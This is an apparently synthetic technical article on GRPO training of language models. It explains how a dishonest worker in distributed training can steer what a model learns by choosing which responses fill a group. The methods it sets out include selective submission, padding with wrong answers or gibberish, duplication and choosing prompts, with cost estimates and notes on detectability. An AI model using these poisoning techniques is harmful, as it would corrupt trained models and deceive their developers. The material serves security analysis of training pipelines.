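# Manipulating group-normalized advantages in GRPO by choosing which responses fill a group

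## How group-relative training works and where outside workers enter

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For each training prompt, the model writes several responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. A response's weight in training therefore depends partly on the other responses in its group. Whoever fills the group has some influence over what the model learns, and in some training runs the responses come from machines run by strangers.

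### From a reward to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it assigns a probability to every complete response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy, written π(y | x). Training adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of numerical weights, so that the expected reward rises:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible responses y.

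Nobody can sum over all possible responses. The way round this goes back to an algorithm of 1992 called REINFORCE, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive step by step. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, and with that substitution the gradient of J becomes an average over the policy's own responses:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

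So the trainer can sample a few responses, score them and average. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases that response's probability fastest. The number in front of it sets how far the parameters move, and a negative number reverses the direction. Methods built on this formula are called policy-gradient methods.

Raw rewards work poorly as multipliers. Suppose a prompt has two typical responses, with rewards of 10 and 11. Both multipliers are large and positive, so training strongly pushes up every sampled response, and over a short stretch the one that gains the most probability is usually the one that happened to be sampled more often. Subtracting 10.5 from each reward gives multipliers of −0.5 and +0.5, so training immediately pushes the worse response down and the better one up. The number subtracted is the baseline, and the result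 is the advantage. The advantage's sign determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of a response, and its size determines how strongly.

Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average update, provided b does not depend on the response itself. The extra term is b · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), which equals b times the gradient of Σ π(y | x). Probabilities sum to 1, so that gradient is zero. A well-chosen baseline reduces noise in the update without biasing it.

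The proof requires the responses to come from π. It follows from the same formula that if they come from some other distribution q, the extra term is b · Σ q(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), which need not be zero. When it isn't zero, the baseline itself changes the expected update to the model. A person who picks which of the model's responses reach the trainer has changed the sampling distribution from π to q, even if the model wrote every response.

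### GRPO and the value model it replaced

The best-known method before GRPO was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, that learns to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a half-written response. This network takes a lot of memory and compute. Shao, Wang and colleagues note in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, that the value model is usually about as large as the model in training. They add that its task is awkward because its predictions have to be accurate at every token, while the reward normally arrives only at the last one. By Wang and colleagues' count, the standard PPO set-up for learning from human preferences keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy, a reward model and the value model.

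GRPO is a critic-free method, meaning that it drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses and uses their mean reward as the baseline. (A response's own reward is part of that mean, a small departure from the condition above.) It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all G rewards. Shao and colleagues print the formula without ε, but other papers, such as *AgentMath* (2025), add this small constant to the divisor for numerical stability. It matters mainly when all rewards in a group are equal, because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero. With ε, every advantage in such a group is zero.

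Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the four responses in a group end in 102, 112, 96 and 107. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, dividing by G, is about 0.433. Ignoring ε, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

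GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and the published attacks on GRPO depend on this. If the correct response opened with an irrelevant remark about the weather, the tokens in that remark would get +1.73, just like the tokens in the arithmetic.

The full objective adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which some later versions leave out, and clipping, which is inherited from PPO. For each token, the trainer divides its probability under the current parameters by its probability under the older ones, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio moves beyond a set range (0.8 to 1.2, say) in the direction the advantage favours, the objective goes flat and that token stops contributing. Clipping limits how far a probability moves over several updates on the same batch, but it doesn't limit the advantage. In the original experiments, Shao and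 colleagues made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1, clipping had no effect, and the advantage alone set each response's share of the update.

Those experiments sampled 64 responses to each question and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

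### Rewards that a program can check

The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned reward model, a network trained to judge responses. Much of the later work instead uses verifiable rewards, which come from rule-based checks such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running the generated code against unit tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that did most to spread the practice, was trained only with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Wang and colleagues recount that its developers avoided neural reward models for this training because a policy under heavy training tends to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

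A typical verifiable reward is 1 or 0. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gave no partial credit to code that passed only some of its tests, so that the model could not earn reward by memorizing the public ones. If a participant dishonestly reports such a reward, a second party can recompute it and catch the false report. However, the rule checks only the answer, and perhaps the formatting, and ignores the rest of the text.

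### Why generation can move to outside machines

GRPO training alternates between generating responses and updating the model's parameters. Updating requires many processors that constantly exchange data, but a machine can generate responses independently with only a copy of the model. Generation also takes more computation. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with volunteers' machines around the world, they used roughly four times as much computation for generation as for updates.

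Outsourcing response generation is practical because responses take little data to send. If outside machines computed gradients instead, each would have to send one number per parameter, or about 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes a number. At four bytes a token, a response of 32,000 tokens (the longest sequence allowed in INTELLECT-2) takes up about 128 kilobytes, some 500,000 times less. The 4,096 responses in one generation step there would have totaled at most about half a gigabyte.

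The trainer still has to send new parameters to the workers. INTELLECT-2's broadcasts moved 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average. *AuroraRL* (2026) treats these broadcasts as the main obstacle on slow networks and shrinks them by exploiting how few parameters each update changes. The more common solution is to let workers continue with older parameters. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a general move towards systems in which the trainer accepts responses from earlier versions of the policy. The tolerable delay seems to depend on the set-up. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss in a small test with delays of up to four steps, while Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, found training stable with a limit of six steps and divergent with a limit of eleven.

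In INTELLECT-2, the trainer computed the probability ratio from its own parameters at the start of the step, not from the parameters that had generated the response, so nothing in the objective corrects for where a response came from. Even a ratio based on the model version that generated the response would correct only for differences between versions, because it has no term for responses that a worker generated and discarded.

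### Who fills the group, and who does the rest

A worker is a machine that generates responses for a training run, and the trainer may not control it. Its operator decides what it submits, so calling a worker dishonest means that its operator is dishonest.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, the first published study of attacks in this setting, distinguish two ways of sharing out the work. In the one they call vertical, each worker takes its own prompts and supplies every response to them. This is whole-group control. In the horizontal one all workers answer the same prompts and each supplies a share of every group, which is partial-group control. With two workers, A and B, and groups of four, the slots fill up like this:

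| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group control, prompt 1 | A | A | A | A |
| Whole-group control, prompt 2 | B | B | B | B |
| Partial-group control, prompt 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Partial-group control, prompt 2 | A | A | B | B |

Each worker supplies the same number of responses under whole-group and partial-group control. If four workers split a batch of 32 prompts with 12 responses each equally, each worker supplies 96 responses, which fill either eight complete groups or three places in each of the 32 groups. A worker with whole-group control alone determines the mean and standard deviation of its groups, whereas under partial-group control these also depend on responses it did not choose and may not have seen.

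Filling the group is one task among four, and existing systems divide them differently.

| System | Chooses prompts | Generates responses | Computes rewards | Computes advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer |
| Blagoev and colleagues, vertical | Worker | Worker | Each recipient | Each recipient |
| Blagoev and colleagues, horizontal | Common selection | Several workers | Each recipient | Each recipient |
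| Jaghouar and colleagues | Fixed by a seed | Worker | Worker | Worker |
| Song and colleagues | Shared data layer | Worker | Worker | Trainer |

The "recipients" in the second and third rows are the other participants. That design has no central trainer. Every machine collects all the responses, scores them and updates its own copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 has a trusted trainer and trusted validators, and a worker cannot choose its prompts because a formula that the validators can recompute selects them. The worker does report its own advantages, which implies that it has all the rewards in a group. Controlling a whole group and choosing prompts freely are separate powers, although a participant has both in the vertical design of Blagoev and colleagues.

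Computing advantages is the crudest of the four to abuse, since a worker could report a large number, but this abuse is also the easiest to prevent, since the trainer can recompute the advantages from the rewards. A false reward takes more work to catch because the trainer has to check the answer again, which for code means rerunning it. A shared list or seed determines the prompts, so workers can't choose them.

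Generation is different because it is the task the trainer wanted to hand over. A worker asked for sixteen responses can generate forty and send the sixteen it prefers. All sixteen are genuine outputs of the right model, and each will receive the correct reward. Withholding the answer key from the worker gives only limited protection. Blagoev and colleagues found that attacks still worked when attackers took the most common answer among their own samples as the likely correct one.

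Suppose the trainer picks the prompts, checks every answer and computes every advantage itself. In the multiplication example, a worker can still replace two of the three wrong responses with correct ones. The response that ended in 102 keeps the same text and reward, but its advantage drops from 1.73 to 0.58, and the advantage of the one remaining wrong response drops from −0.58 to −1.73. If every reward is correct and the trainer has made no mistake, what can a worker still change by choosing the group's members, and how much?

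## How a group's composition sets each response's advantage

When every reward is 0 or 1, a worker can change a group's advantages only by changing the fraction of responses that are correct. With graded rewards, the worker has more choices and can even change whether training makes a given response more or less likely.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

Take a group in which a fraction p of the G responses are correct. The mean reward is p. A correct response lies 1 − p above the mean and an incorrect one lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

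p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The standard deviation is the square root of this. Dividing each distance by it, and ignoring ε, gives

- correct response: +√((1 − p)/p)
- incorrect response: −√(p/(1 − p))

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive the same two expressions. In a group of eight they produce these values:

| Correct responses in the group | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each incorrect response |
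|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

In a group of eight, a correct response gets seven times as large an advantage when the other seven are incorrect as when only one of them is. For a group of size G this ratio is G − 1, so it is 63 for the groups of 64 that *DeepSeekMath* uses.

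The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Some derivations, including the one in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Doing so multiplies every advantage by √((G − 1)/G), about 0.94 for a group of eight, so a lone correct response has an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65.

### Limits that hold for any rewards

A group's advantages are measured from the group's mean, so they sum to zero. If a worker raises one response's advantage, the other responses' combined advantage falls by the same amount.

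The squared advantages also have a fixed sum. By the definition of variance, the squared distances of the rewards from their mean add up to G times the variance, and dividing by the variance leaves G, the number of responses. This holds for any rewards that are not all equal, so the group's composition only determines how that total is divided among the responses.

From these two facts follows a ceiling on any single advantage. Suppose one response has advantage a. Its G − 1 companions have advantages that sum to −a, and the squares of those are smallest when all the companions are equal, in which case they add up to a²/(G − 1). Since all the squares together make G,

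a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and so a² ≤ G − 1.

In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, which is 2.65 for a group of eight, 3.87 for sixteen and 7.94 for sixty-four. Normalizing by the sample standard deviation instead of the population standard deviation makes the squared advantages sum to G − 1 and lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G.

A response reaches the ceiling exactly when the other responses in its group all have the same reward and its own reward is different. The size of that difference doesn't affect the advantage, which causes problems when rewards are graded.

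### Inflation and dilution

Inflation means increasing the magnitude of a response's advantage by grouping it with responses that scored differently, and dilution means reducing it by grouping it with responses that scored the same. Both also work on incorrect responses. An incorrect response gets an advantage of −2.65 when the other seven responses in its group are correct, but only −0.38 when six of those seven are also incorrect.

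Honest sampling also inflates and dilutes advantages by chance. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that the mean of a small group is a noisy estimate of the model's true average reward. When the estimate is too low, every response in the group gets too high an advantage. They generated 128 responses to each of 80 tasks, treated the mean of the 128 as the true average, and repeatedly drew groups of eight. The group mean was too low in nearly half of the draws.

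Random sampling rarely produces the extreme rows of the table, though. If a model solves a prompt half the time, the chance that a given correct response is grouped with seven incorrect ones is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. A worker that generates extra responses can assemble that group once it has one correct response and seven incorrect ones.

### When the sign can change

With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean of a mixed group lies strictly between 0 and 1. Correct responses are always above the mean and incorrect ones always below it, so the choice of other responses in the group can't make training suppress a correct response or reinforce an incorrect one. This holds for any reward with exactly two values and a mean baseline, with or without division by the group's standard deviation. However, *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that all failed responses in a mixed group get the same negative advantage,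 so a response with one slip at the end is penalized as much as one that was wrong throughout.

With graded rewards, the other responses in a group can change the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose a response scores 0.6 and the other seven score 0.2 each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.132, so the response's advantage is 0.35/0.132, or +2.65. If the other seven score 1.0 instead, the mean is 0.95 and the same response gets −2.65. Its text and score are the same in both groups, and every score may be accurate.

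This happens in ordinary training without any dishonest worker. Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two answers to a coding or mathematics problem was correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In an early training batch that they describe as representative, 18% of the responses were wrong verdicts with a positive advantage. In one of their examples, the reward was −1 and the group's mean was −1.125, so the wrong verdict was 0.125 above average.

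If seven responses in a group of eight score −1 and one scores −2, the mean is −1.125. After dividing by the standard deviation, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the remaining one gets −2.65. Training then reinforces seven wrong responses because one response scored even lower.

Even when correctness is all or nothing, rewards can take intermediate values because trainers often add bonuses for formatting or style. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can then get a negative advantage. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns another 0.5, and a group has six correct, well-formatted responses, one correct response with poor formatting, and one that earns nothing. The rewards are 1.5 (six times), 1.0 and 0. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 (six times), −0.5 and −2.5. Training then lowers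 the probability of the correct but poorly formatted response because most of the other responses in its group were better formatted.

### Near-ties

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged apart from the effect of ε. So one response scoring 0.501 beside seven scoring 0.500 gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as one correct answer beside seven wrong ones. If the scores came from a learned reward model, the 0.001 difference may well be noise, yet the response still gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. A worker that can predict the reward model's scores therefore needs only a tiny difference in the right direction to produce a large advantage.

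The constant ε in the divisor limits this only when it is comparable in size to the standard deviation, which is about 0.00033 in the near-tie. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, a reference page for a training library, gives a default ε of 0.000001, and the function skips the division when the standard deviation is exactly zero. Adding that default to the standard deviation lowers the advantage only from 2.65 to 2.64. The gap between the rewards would have to shrink from 0.001 to about 0.000003 before ε halved the advantage.

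The position of ε also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses a version that adds ε to the variance, before the square root. An ε of one millionth is large compared with the near-tie's variance of about 0.0000001, so the near-tie's advantage drops to 0.83. With binary rewards, ε has little effect in either position, because a mixed group of eight always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

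### Giving a uniform group a signal

Inflation and dilution change the size of an update that would have happened anyway. A uniform group, in which all rewards are equal, produces no update, but a worker can create one by swapping in a response with a different reward. If the worker replaces one response in an all-correct group of eight with a wrong one, the seven remaining correct responses each get an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

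*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that in one training run with groups of four, 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform, meaning that all four responses received the same reward. Larger groups are uniform less often. If the model solves a prompt with probability q, all G responses receive the same reward with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For q = 0.9, this probability is 66% with four responses, 43% with eight, and about 0.1% with sixty-four.

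Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, gave uniform groups a signal to get more out of easy training problems. They kept about 4,300 mathematics problems that the untrained model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. During training, they replaced two of the eight responses in all-correct groups with wrong solutions that they instructed the model to write. By the formula, each correct response in such a group gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

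For comparison, they left the responses unchanged and added zeros to the list of rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. Three extra zeros give each of the eight correct responses an advantage of +0.61, nearly the same as before, but there are no incorrect responses for training to make less likely. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks for two Qwen3 models.

| Training on the easy problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
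|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two wrong responses per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Three zeros added to the statistics | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Changing two members of a group made a difference of about 2.5 points on both models. The added zeros helped the smaller model but left the larger one near its starting score, well below standard GRPO. Two models from one family are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the suppressed text accounts for part of the effect and that a positive advantage on the correct responses isn't enough by itself.

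### The push on one response and on all the successes

A worker can give a single response the largest advantage by making it the only correct one in the group. Often, though, the target would be a trait that many responses can share, such as the remark about the weather in the multiplication example. The worker would then try to maximize the total advantage of all responses with that trait.

GRPO averages the contributions of the G responses. Correct responses make up a fraction p of the group and each has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so their combined push is

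p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

The incorrect responses together get an equal and opposite push. Li and colleagues use this identity to rewrite the objective as the group's standard deviation times the amount by which the average probability ratio of the correct responses exceeds that of the incorrect ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the equivalent result that the absolute advantages in a group sum to 2G√(p(1 − p)).

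The combined push from the correct responses is strongest at p = 1/2, when half the group is correct. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 with one correct response, 0.43 with two, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four, and then it falls. A lone correct response has its gradient multiplied by 2.65, but four correct responses that share a trait push that trait about 1.5 times as hard as the lone one could. Blagoev and colleagues plot the same curve for poisoned responses.

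GRPO's weight on a prompt with success rate p can be written as √(p(1 − p)) or as its inverse, depending on which quantity it multiplies. The GRPO update is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average gradient directions of correct and incorrect responses. The gradient of the success rate is p(1 − p) times that same difference, so the update is also 1/√(p(1 − p)) times the gradient of the success rate. Some papers, including *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), use this second form, whose weight is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

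That conversion assumes the group is a fair sample from the model. If a worker has selected the responses, the group's p no longer estimates the model's success rate, and the average directions no longer represent the model's typical successes and failures. The combined-push formula still holds because it uses only the responses the trainer received.

It also extends to traits that appear in only some of the responses. Let a fraction s of the correct responses and a fraction f of the incorrect ones have the trait. Adding up their advantages and dividing by G gives a net push of

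√(p(1 − p)) · (s − f).

If all four correct responses in a group of eight open with the weather remark and none of the four incorrect ones do, the net push on it is 0.50. If two of the incorrect ones also open with it, the push drops to 0.25. If all eight open with it, the push is zero. To teach a trait by selection, a worker therefore needs incorrect responses without the trait as well as correct ones with it. The formula is exact for an identical opening when the trainer weights all tokens equally. It is approximate for a phrase that appears in different places, because the gradient for the same words depends on what precedes them.

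Under partial-group control, the worker can't set p alone, and its responses have less effect when more of the honest workers' responses are correct. Suppose the worker fills two places of eight with correct responses that have the trait, and honest workers fill the other six with responses that don't. If none of those six is correct, p is 0.25 and the push on the trait is 0.43. If three are correct, p is 0.625, s is 0.4, and the push falls to 0.19. If all six are correct, the group is uniform and the push is zero.

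### What happens to the failing companions

When a worker adds wrong responses to a group to raise a correct response's advantage, training also makes those wrong responses less likely. In a group with one correct response and seven wrong ones, each wrong response gets an advantage of −0.38, for a total of −2.65. In an evenly split group, each wrong response gets −1.00. The negative advantage applies to every token in a wrong response, so sound steps lose probability along with the mistake, except where the correct responses contain the same steps and offset the loss.

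Negative advantages can be a side effect of promoting one response, but a worker can also use them deliberately to discourage a style or method. It submits one wrong response that uses the style or method alongside seven correct ones, which gives the wrong response the largest negative advantage possible in a group of eight. Since the worker can choose which of many genuine failures to submit, it can influence what the model unlearns as well as what it learns.

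### Rewards that depend on the group

So far, each response's reward has depended only on that response, and the other responses in the group have affected only the mean and the divisor. In some newer methods, the reward also depends on the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen such methods. One multiplies a response's quality by its average distance in meaning from the other responses, another penalizes answers that are frequent in the group, and another rewards a response for the share of the other responses that it beats.

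When rewards depend on the whole group, a response affects the other responses' rewards, which enter the baseline. To raise the group's average reward, the update should credit a response for raising the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues' main result, which assumes honest sampling and a mean baseline without the divisor, is that GRPO instead gives this effect a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size. A response therefore gains by lowering the others' rewards. For a bonus based on differences between pairs of responses, they prove that the update keeps only (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of the bonus's proper weight, which is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight.

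In a group of two equally good answers, a bonus for distance from the other answer is the same for both, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Both advantages are zero whether the answers are different or identical. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two responses it preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

The effect on a trained model can be large. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country, using a reward that penalized a response for matching others in its group. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and the model gave nearly the same answer every time. With groups of four or eight, the error ended at 0.18. A corrected version of GRPO, which credits each response with what it adds to the group, lowered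 the error to between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes.

A worker that selects companions can go further and change the sign of a correct response's advantage. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, and each earns 1 plus a small bonus λ times the share of its companions that used a different method. If one response uses algebra and its three companions use geometry, the algebraic one earns 1 + λ, the others earn 1 + λ/3, and standard GRPO gives the algebraic response an advantage of +1.73. If two of the geometric companions are replaced with algebraic ones, the original response earns 1 + λ/3 and its advantage falls to −0.58. The worker can therefore make the model use algebra less by submitting more correct algebraic responses. These advantages don't depend on the size of λ unless it is small enough for ε to matter.

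The guarantee against sign reversal with two-valued rewards also fails in TTRL, a method for training without known answers that rewards each response for agreeing with the group's majority answer. Suppose five of eight responses to 17 × 6 end in 102 and three end in 112. Each response ending in 102 earns 1 and has an advantage of +0.77. If a worker replaces two of those five with responses ending in 112, the majority answer becomes 112, and the three responses that still end in 102 each earn 0 and have an advantage of −1.29.

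## Ways to control a group, and evidence that selection changes learning

The examples so far have assumed that a worker has whatever responses it needs. The ways of getting them differ in how much sampling they require and in whether the model being trained wrote the text.

### Five ways to shape a group

The simplest method is selection, in which the worker generates extra responses and chooses which to submit. In one attack, Blagoev and colleagues sampled 80 responses to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward.

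Selection can only amplify what the model already does. If the model never opens a solution with a remark about the weather, extra sampling won't produce one, so the worker has to write the response or have another model write it. Such a response can contain anything that doesn't lower the reward, but the model in training may give it a very low probability, which the trainer can measure.

A worker can also deliberately include wrong responses, because correct responses get no advantage when every response in the group is correct. It can wait for the model to fail, tell the model to answer wrongly, or submit nonsense. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that a worker that controls the whole group should fill half of it with the responses it wants to promote and the other half with gibberish.

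Repetition means submitting the same response several times. By the formulas for 0/1 rewards, one correct response grouped with seven wrong ones gets an advantage of +2.65. If the worker submits four copies of it with four wrong responses, each copy gets +1.00, for a total of +4.00. Copying takes no extra sampling, but exact duplicates of a long response are easy to spot.

Finally, a worker may be able to choose the prompt, which determines how easy it is to fill the group. If the model solves a prompt half the time, a balanced group often occurs without any selection. The prompt can also determine whether the target behaviour fits. To teach a model that 2 and 2 make 5, Blagoev and colleagues needed questions in which that calculation comes up naturally. This was the only one of their four attacks that required choosing prompts.

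A worker that reports false rewards or token probabilities doesn't need any of these methods, because it needs to supply only one response in a group. Suppose the trainer uses the worker's reported probability as the denominator of the ratio that multiplies the advantage. If the worker reports 0.25 for a token whose probability was 0.5, the ratio doubles from 1 to 2. Clipping then removes the token from the update if its advantage is positive, but if its advantage is negative, the push to lower the token's probability doubles. A trainer can prevent this by computing the probabilities itself, as in INTELLECT-2. Recomputing rewards and probabilities doesn't detect selection, however, because the values reported for a selected group are correct.

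### What selection costs

If a fraction w of the model's responses are of the kind a worker needs, the worker must draw 1/w samples on average to get one. Suppose the model solves a prompt 90% of the time and the worker needs four genuine failures and four correct responses for a group of eight. Getting the four failures takes 4/0.1 = 40 samples on average, while an honest worker draws only eight in total. By the fourth failure, the worker almost always has four correct responses too. The same calculation gives the following averages for other groups of eight.

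| Model's success rate | 1 correct, 7 wrong | 4 correct, 4 wrong | 7 correct, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 70 | 40 | 13 |
| 99% | 700 | 400 | 100 |

Selecting for a trait takes more samples. If the model succeeds 90% of the time and one in twenty correct responses has the trait, collecting four correct responses with the trait takes an average of 4/(0.9 × 0.05), or about 89 samples, before the worker looks for suitable failures.

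Honest trainers who want mixed groups need similar extra computation. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled each prompt until it had enough correct and enough incorrect responses, up to a limit of 32, and then trained on four. Compared with GRPO in groups of four, the average training step went from 102 to 290 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 236 to 375 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter one. The relative increase was smaller for the larger model partly because updating it took up more of each step. For the smaller model, the number of samples fell at first as correct answers became easier to find, then rose again after about 300 steps because failures had become rare. A worker that depends on genuine failures would also need more samples as training succeeds.

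Hard prompts need many samples because correct responses are rare. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the questions in the MATH training set.

A worker can reduce the number of samples it needs by combining methods. At a 90% success rate, it needs about 11 samples to get four correct responses and one failure, and it can copy the failure three times. Telling the model to fail takes about one sample per failure. Sampling at a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which produces more varied answers. All three shortcuts leave traces that plain selection doesn't, because the submitted responses are no longer separate samples from the model under the agreed settings.

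If the worker has spare capacity, generation time also grows more slowly than the number of samples. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) measured generation with a 3-billion-parameter model on eight processors. As they raised the number of responses per processor from 8 to 512, the generation time per token fell by a factor of 21.

### Training on a chosen subset

Xu and colleagues used this difference between generation and updating to speed up honest training. In their tests, updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per processor, long before generation reached its limit. Their method, PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), generates n responses to each prompt and trains only on the subset of m responses with the largest reward variance.

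There are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 responses from 64, too many to check. Xu and colleagues prove that the highest-variance subset of m responses always consists of the k highest rewards and the m − k lowest, for some k. Suppose a subset includes a response that scored below the subset's mean but leaves out one that scored lower still. Swapping in the lower-scoring one can't reduce the variance, because its reward lies farther from the old mean. The same argument applies to scores above the mean. Repeating these swaps leaves only responses from the two ends of the ranking, so the program can sort the rewards and try each value of k.

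With rewards of 0 and 1 and an even m, taking half the group from the highest-reward responses and half from the lowest-reward responses is optimal. If the model has produced at least m/2 correct and at least m/2 wrong responses, the group is evenly split. If there are fewer of either kind, the group includes all of them. An even split also gives correct responses their greatest combined push, so honest trainers looking for a strong signal and dishonest workers looking for influence want the same proportions.

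Two other papers support choosing responses with varied rewards. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, provided the gradients of the probability ratios are bounded. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) approximates the responses above and below the mean reward as two clusters and finds that the gradient is largest when half the group succeeds. Both results concern the size of an update, and neither shows whether its direction is good.

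Xu and colleagues tested PODS in six settings, with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and chemistry questions. PODS reached 99% of standard GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as standard GRPO did. This speedup alone doesn't prove that composition matters. In the two settings with several processors, for example, both methods generated 512 responses per prompt, but PODS trained on only 128 of them, so its updates took less compute.

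Their comparison of selection rules is better evidence. On school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, they compared the largest-variance rule with keeping the highest-reward responses, choosing at random, and choosing evenly across the range of rewards. The largest-variance rule stayed ahead throughout training. The rules differed only in which responses they kept, so the group's composition must account for the difference, at least in this setting.

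Xu and colleagues also warn that keeping only the best responses can significantly harm performance because the model gets no negative feedback. More specifically, if 16 or more of 64 responses have full marks, the best 16 all have the same reward, so the advantage formula gives each of them an advantage of zero. A dishonest worker that controls the whole group therefore gains nothing by submitting only perfect responses, however carefully it has chosen their wording.

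### Which responses the statistics cover

A trainer that discards some responses can compute the mean and standard deviation from the responses it kept or from everything it generated. Suppose 56 of 64 responses are correct and the trainer keeps eight correct and eight wrong ones. Their advantages are +1.00 and −1.00 if the statistics come from the kept responses, but +0.38 and −2.65 if they come from all 64. In the second case, the 16 advantages add up to about −18 instead of zero, so training pushes down much harder on the wrong responses than it pushes up on the correct ones.

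In the same setting as the comparison of rules, Xu and colleagues got better accuracy when they computed the statistics from the kept responses rather than from all sampled responses. They suggest that the statistics should match the data used in the update. Xiong and colleagues instead took the mean from every sampled response, and their method reached an average accuracy of 47.6% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.3% for standard GRPO. Their algorithm differed in other ways too, so the two results don't show which choice is better in general.

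With a dishonest worker, the trainer doesn't have this choice. It never receives the discarded responses, so it can compute statistics only from the ones the worker kept. A model that solves a prompt 90% of the time then appears to solve it half the time.

If the worker or trainer selects responses only by reward, choosing at random among the correct ones and among the incorrect ones, the average direction of a prompt's update stays the same. This is because random choice doesn't change the expected average gradient direction of either kind of response. Only the multiplier √(p(1 − p)) changes. At a 90% success rate, moving from a large honest group to an evenly split one raises the multiplier from 0.30 to 0.50.

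A worker that also selects by content, keeping only the correct responses with a certain trait, changes the averages. PODS doesn't test selection by content, but its results show that selecting by reward alone is enough to alter training, and a dishonest worker isn't limited to selecting by reward.

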